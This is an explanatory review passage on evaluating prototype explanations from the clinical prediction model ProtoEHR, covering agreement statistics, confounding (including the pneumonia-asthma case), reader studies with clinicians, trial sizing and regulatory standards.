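Suppose two clinicians judge 40 lists. Both see a theme in 24, neither sees a theme in 4, and each alone sees a theme in 6 of the other 12. They agree on 28 lists, or 70%. But each said "yes" to 30 lists, so we would expect them to agree on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.2, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For more than two clinicians, researchers can use a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa.

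The themes that clinicians name also need to match. If one clinician calls prototype 0 "heart surgery", another "severe illness" and a third "complications", all three see a clear theme but understand the prototype differently. Two other people who don't know which lists are real could sort the names into groups before anyone calculates agreement.

For individual patients, the most useful comparison is between explanations of right and wrong predictions. If clinicians find both equally convincing, the explanations can't help them recognise the model's mistakes. Clinicians who are just as convinced by another patient's prototypes are probably not comparing the prototypes with the patient.

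## Deciding whether clinicians can act on the weights

Clinicians may agree with an explanation and still have no better idea what to do for the patient. Cai and colleagues propose two uses for ProtoEHR's weights. Clinicians could pinpoint conditions that may have made a patient deteriorate, and managers who see the same prototype in many patients could inspect its codes to prevent device faults or oversights. For the first use, clinicians would need evidence about causes. For the second, managers would need a way to tell an unusual pattern from a normal one.

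### Association and cause

The weights reflect which codes tend to accompany long stays. If a code is common among long-stay patients, the condition may have lengthened the stay, the long stay may have led to the condition, or something else may have caused both. A model can predict equally well in all three cases, so clinicians can't use its accuracy or a deletion test to determine which one applies.

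In the following invented example, tube feeding has no effect on length of stay, but severely ill patients receive it more often:

| Patients | Tube-fed | Long stays among them | Not tube-fed | Long stays among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 600 | 300 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Less ill | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 700 | 310 (44%) | 1,300 | 290 (22%) |

Overall, tube-fed patients are twice as likely to have a long stay. A model with data on tube feeding but not on severity would correctly predict longer stays for them, and an explanation that named tube feeding would be faithful. But withholding the feeding would not shorten anyone's stay and could do harm. ProtoEHR's inputs include diagnoses, which partly indicate severity, but not vital signs or laboratory results.

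The published codes also concern length of stay, and a planned operation can require a long stay without any deterioration.

To support the claim about deterioration, researchers would need to know when each condition began, which the codes from a finished stay don't show. They would then compare patients who were equally ill beforehand and see whether those who developed the condition did worse. For treatments, a randomised trial would give stronger evidence, because random assignment also balances unmeasured differences.

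### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case of a faithful explanation that would mislead clinicians about treatment. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned an easily readable rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of death.

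The model's rule that asthma predicts a lower risk of death from pneumonia was true of the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A deletion test would have confirmed that the model used the rule. But if a hospital had sent asthma patients home because of it, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

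ProtoEHR could learn a similar pattern when it predicts death. Suppose one prototype represents patients whose dangerous condition leads doctors to monitor them closely. If the monitoring works, the prototype could lower the predicted risk, even though its most enriched code would be the one for the dangerous condition.

The asthma case also supports using readable models, because people noticed the rule before a hospital acted on it. Caruana and colleagues' own model showed the effect of asthma as a separate term, which experts could remove or correct. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* makes the same case more generally, warning that a black box may rely on spurious correlations that stay hidden until they cause errors in practice.

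An importance weight would not have exposed the asthma rule so easily. It would have shown that a patient matched an asthma prototype, but not that the match lowered the predicted risk. A doctor would need the signed contribution to see that.

### Which codes a clinician could change

The two lists of codes that Cai and colleagues published contain 18 different categories. Few of them suggest anything that a clinician could do:

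| Categories | What a clinician could do |
|---|---|
| Hypertension; lipid disorders; chest pain; alcohol-related disorders; cardiac dysrhythmias | Treat the condition, as they would without the model |
| Coronary bypass; heart-lung machine; other operations on vessels; vascular catheterization; tube or vein feeding | Decide against the treatment, though the patient may need it |
| Chest X-ray; electrocardiogram; CT scan | Order more or fewer tests, probably with little effect on recovery |
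| Complications of surgical procedures or medical care | Try to prevent them, but the category doesn't say which complication |
| Residual codes; other aftercare; other diagnostic procedures; other therapeutic procedures | Nothing, because the categories are too vague |

Complications are the clearest target for prevention, but surgeons already know that they prolong a stay. The short-stay list is even less useful as advice. It includes alcohol-related disorders and chest X-rays, but that doesn't mean drinking or another X-ray would shorten a stay.

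In other prototype models, the step from association to cause is more explicit. The system by Rana and colleagues simulates how a person's diabetes risk would fall if they adopted the lifestyle of a healthy prototype. The simulation rests on the assumption that the lifestyle causes the lower risk. If good health is part of why people exercise more, copying them will lower risk less than the system predicts.

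### Recurring prototypes as a warning for managers

Cai and colleagues suggest that managers inspect a prototype's codes if it "repeatedly occurs for different patients". But developers train prototypes to represent typical cases, so recurrence is normal. A heart surgery prototype will recur in any hospital that performs heart surgery. Managers would have to know whether a prototype occurs more often than expected for their mix of patients.

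Suppose a hospital discharges 200 patients a week, and on average eight of them have a weight above 0.5 on prototype 0. If managers treated 16 or more such patients in one week as an alarm, chance alone would trigger it in only about 0.7% of weeks. Checking 16 prototypes every week means 832 checks a year, so if the other prototypes behaved the same way, managers would get about six false alarms a year.

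A real alarm would also be hard to trace, because ProtoEHR's input doesn't identify devices, wards or staff. The category names match those of the Clinical Classifications Software, a US scheme for grouping codes. That scheme has a separate category for complications of devices, implants and grafts, but neither published list includes it.

Managers could also count complication codes directly, and Cai and colleagues don't show that prototypes would reveal a problem that such counts would miss. Still, this use is less demanding than the one for clinicians, because a cluster of unusual cases can be a good reason to read the patients' records before anyone knows the cause.

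### How prototype explanations affected estimates of gestational age

Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires experiments with clinicians. The survey by Le and colleagues includes only one reader study with clinicians, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). In that study, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training) estimated gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed, from ultrasound images of the fetal head.

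Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw the same estimate with an explanation in the third. The explanation matched regions of the image with similar regions of training images whose gestational age was known. Nicolson and colleagues had simplified the model so that four prototypes covered 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%.

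| Measure | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The predictions clearly helped. The explanations produced a small but statistically significant rise in confidence. Error also fell further and trust changed, but neither change was significant.

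Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance partly by the weight of advice, which is how far a clinician moves towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, the model predicts 24 and the clinician settles on 23, the weight is 3/4, or 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was again not significant.

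Relying more on the model is good only when the model is right, so Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. They counted how often clinicians moved towards the model when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, or did not do so when it was less accurate. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

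#### Different effects on different clinicians

Clinicians varied widely around these averages. With explanations, six became more accurate, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. One of those four wrote that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's opinion, so they did not look at its predictions. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so unhelpful explanations put this clinician off a good source of advice.

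Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. But clinicians' age, experience and earlier views on AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have selected suitable users in advance.

The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its statistical test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each. Using the published changes to compare each clinician with themselves gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% interval from a 4.5-day improvement to a 1.7-day worsening. The explanations always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

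The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally measure the fetal head and compare the result with a growth chart, and they had no training in judging age by eye. Doctors might respond differently to a list of codes for conditions they treat every day. But ProtoEHR's prototypes don't correspond to real patients, so its explanations would lack the concrete examples that the sonographers saw.

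### Acceptance of explanations for length of stay

The user study closest to ProtoEHR's main example is in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach Using Graph Learning* (Guo, Bardhan and colleagues, 2024). Their model predicts whether a patient will leave intensive care within seven days and uses attention to show which features and pairs of features matter. Six intensive care physicians in Texas rated their agreement with statements based on its explanations, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

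The physicians tended to disagree with statements about whole groups of patients, giving them average ratings below 3. They gave an average rating of 3.33 to a statement about the effect of age and respiratory disease on one patient's stay, which the researchers describe as general agreement. With six raters, that average could come from two who agreed and four who were neutral. Four of the six physicians wrote that the model could improve the planning of staff and resources.

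The survey measured acceptance, and no physician made a decision with the model's help. Acceptance can rise without any gain in accuracy. The model was right for about 77% of patients, so if an explanation led doctors to accept 20 more of every 100 predictions, regardless of whether the predictions were right, about 15 of those 20 would be correct and five wrong. If the doctors alone would have been right about 17 of those 20 patients, the explanation would have made their decisions worse.

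The same limit applies to *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), in which 63 surgeons and physicians saw results in several formats. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with SHAP, a common method that assigns part of a prediction to each input. This finding is useful for designing a display, but it doesn't show that the clinicians rejected bad advice more often.

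### Other studies of clinicians' decisions

#### Studies that found a benefit

Many studies report better decisions. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 34 studies that measured effects on clinical decisions. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of them and did not change significantly in four. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations, the kind most similar to prototypes.

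Two studies of single conditions both report a benefit, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) for skin cancer and *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) for diabetic eye disease. The eye study had six readers, three of whom were co-authors.

Such results can exaggerate the benefit of explanations. Another study in the review found that accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. If the comparison is with unaided clinicians, the predictions alone may account for most of the gain, as they did for gestational age. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers have to compare predictions shown with explanations to the same predictions shown alone.

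Tests of whether clinicians can act on the weights also have to include wrong predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study that varied whether the advice given to clinicians was correct. With explanations, clinicians did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This is the most relevant kind of positive result because it concerns clinicians' ability to recognise mistakes.

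#### Studies that found no benefit or possible harm

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the clinical evidence less favourably. Almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice, but they don't necessarily help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect. The effect also depends on the user. In experiments on skin disease, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

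*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The study shows that clinicians can't be relied on to catch a faulty model by looking at its explanations. It doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop in accuracy, because the drop reflects the biased predictions and the explanations together.

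The form of an explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that, in a study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), radiologists who saw which features of the image mattered were more accurate than those who saw explanations based on prototypes. A fair trial of ProtoEHR should therefore compare its explanations with a simple list of the patient's most influential codes.

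#### Treatment advice based on similar patients

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) offers a test closer to health records. It used a model that finds the 100 most similar cases in MIMIC-IV, groups them by the treatment they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

They randomly assigned 228 US critical care physicians to one of three forms of advice and gave them four to six difficult cases. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five experts had rated every treatment option beforehand, which allowed the researchers to count how often physicians chose a best-rated one:

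| Advice | Best-rated choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They often improved on poor recommendations by choosing a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of drugs that raise blood pressure.

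The experiment compared forms of advice and did not test explanations separately. But it shows that a model's performance on stored records is a poor guide to its effect on decisions. On 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations had looked better overall than the treatments doctors chose, though not in complex cases. The asthma problem could also affect its advice. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who were less ill in ways the record doesn't show, that treatment would have a low death rate without being better.

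#### How large a trial would have to be

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support and finds that they typically involve fewer than 25 clinicians. Studies this small can easily miss a modest effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 decisions in each group, equivalent to 25 clinicians with 50 cases each. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

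A trial of ProtoEHR would need at least three groups: clinicians without the model, clinicians with its predictions, and clinicians with predictions and explanations. The researchers should report decisions separately for right and wrong predictions. They should also choose a decision that length of stay can influence, such as when to arrange a care home place.

### Legal requirements

In the US, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on the software. Under the EU's AI Act, as Nicolson and colleagues quote it, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to "correctly interpret" its output with the help of the tools available. An importance weight would probably not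 meet either standard. A doctor who reads "prototype 0: 0.62" can't see whether the prototype raises or lowers the prediction, which of the patient's codes produced the match, or how reliable the model is for similar patients. Signed contributions, tested descriptions of the prototypes and clear information about the data would come closer. Nicolson and colleagues also object that the EU requirement is based on the assumption that explanations improve oversight, whereas some clinicians in their study did worse with them.

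### Which uses the evidence supports

Which checks the weights need depends on how people use them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a 2026 interview study, a nurse suggested that assigning a bed may need less explanation than diagnosing pneumonia. A bed manager mainly needs an accurate forecast, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the treatment will change. Developers often don't test how their models affect decisions. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, for example, acknowledges that its researchers did not assess their models' effects on decisions or patients' outcomes.

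| Use | Checks required | Has published work met them? |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Signed contributions, edited records and deletion tests | Not for ProtoEHR; the asthma case shows that readable models can reveal errors |
| Auditing patient groups afterwards | Enriched codes, repeated training, allowance for coding habits and a comparison with simple code counts | Not for ProtoEHR, although codes from finished stays are acceptable for this use |
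| Planning beds | Inputs available at the time of planning, accuracy on future patients and a comparison with the hospital's current forecasts | No; four of six physicians surveyed by Guo, Bardhan and colleagues expected a benefit, but the survey did not measure one |
| Explaining a prediction at the bedside | Inputs available at that moment, tests of faithfulness, blinded ratings and a trial that includes wrong predictions | Not for ProtoEHR; for ultrasound images, Nicolson and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations |
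| Choosing treatment | Evidence that the treatment changes the outcome, preferably from a randomised trial, and a trial of decisions made with the model | No; in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, no form of advice was significantly better than none |
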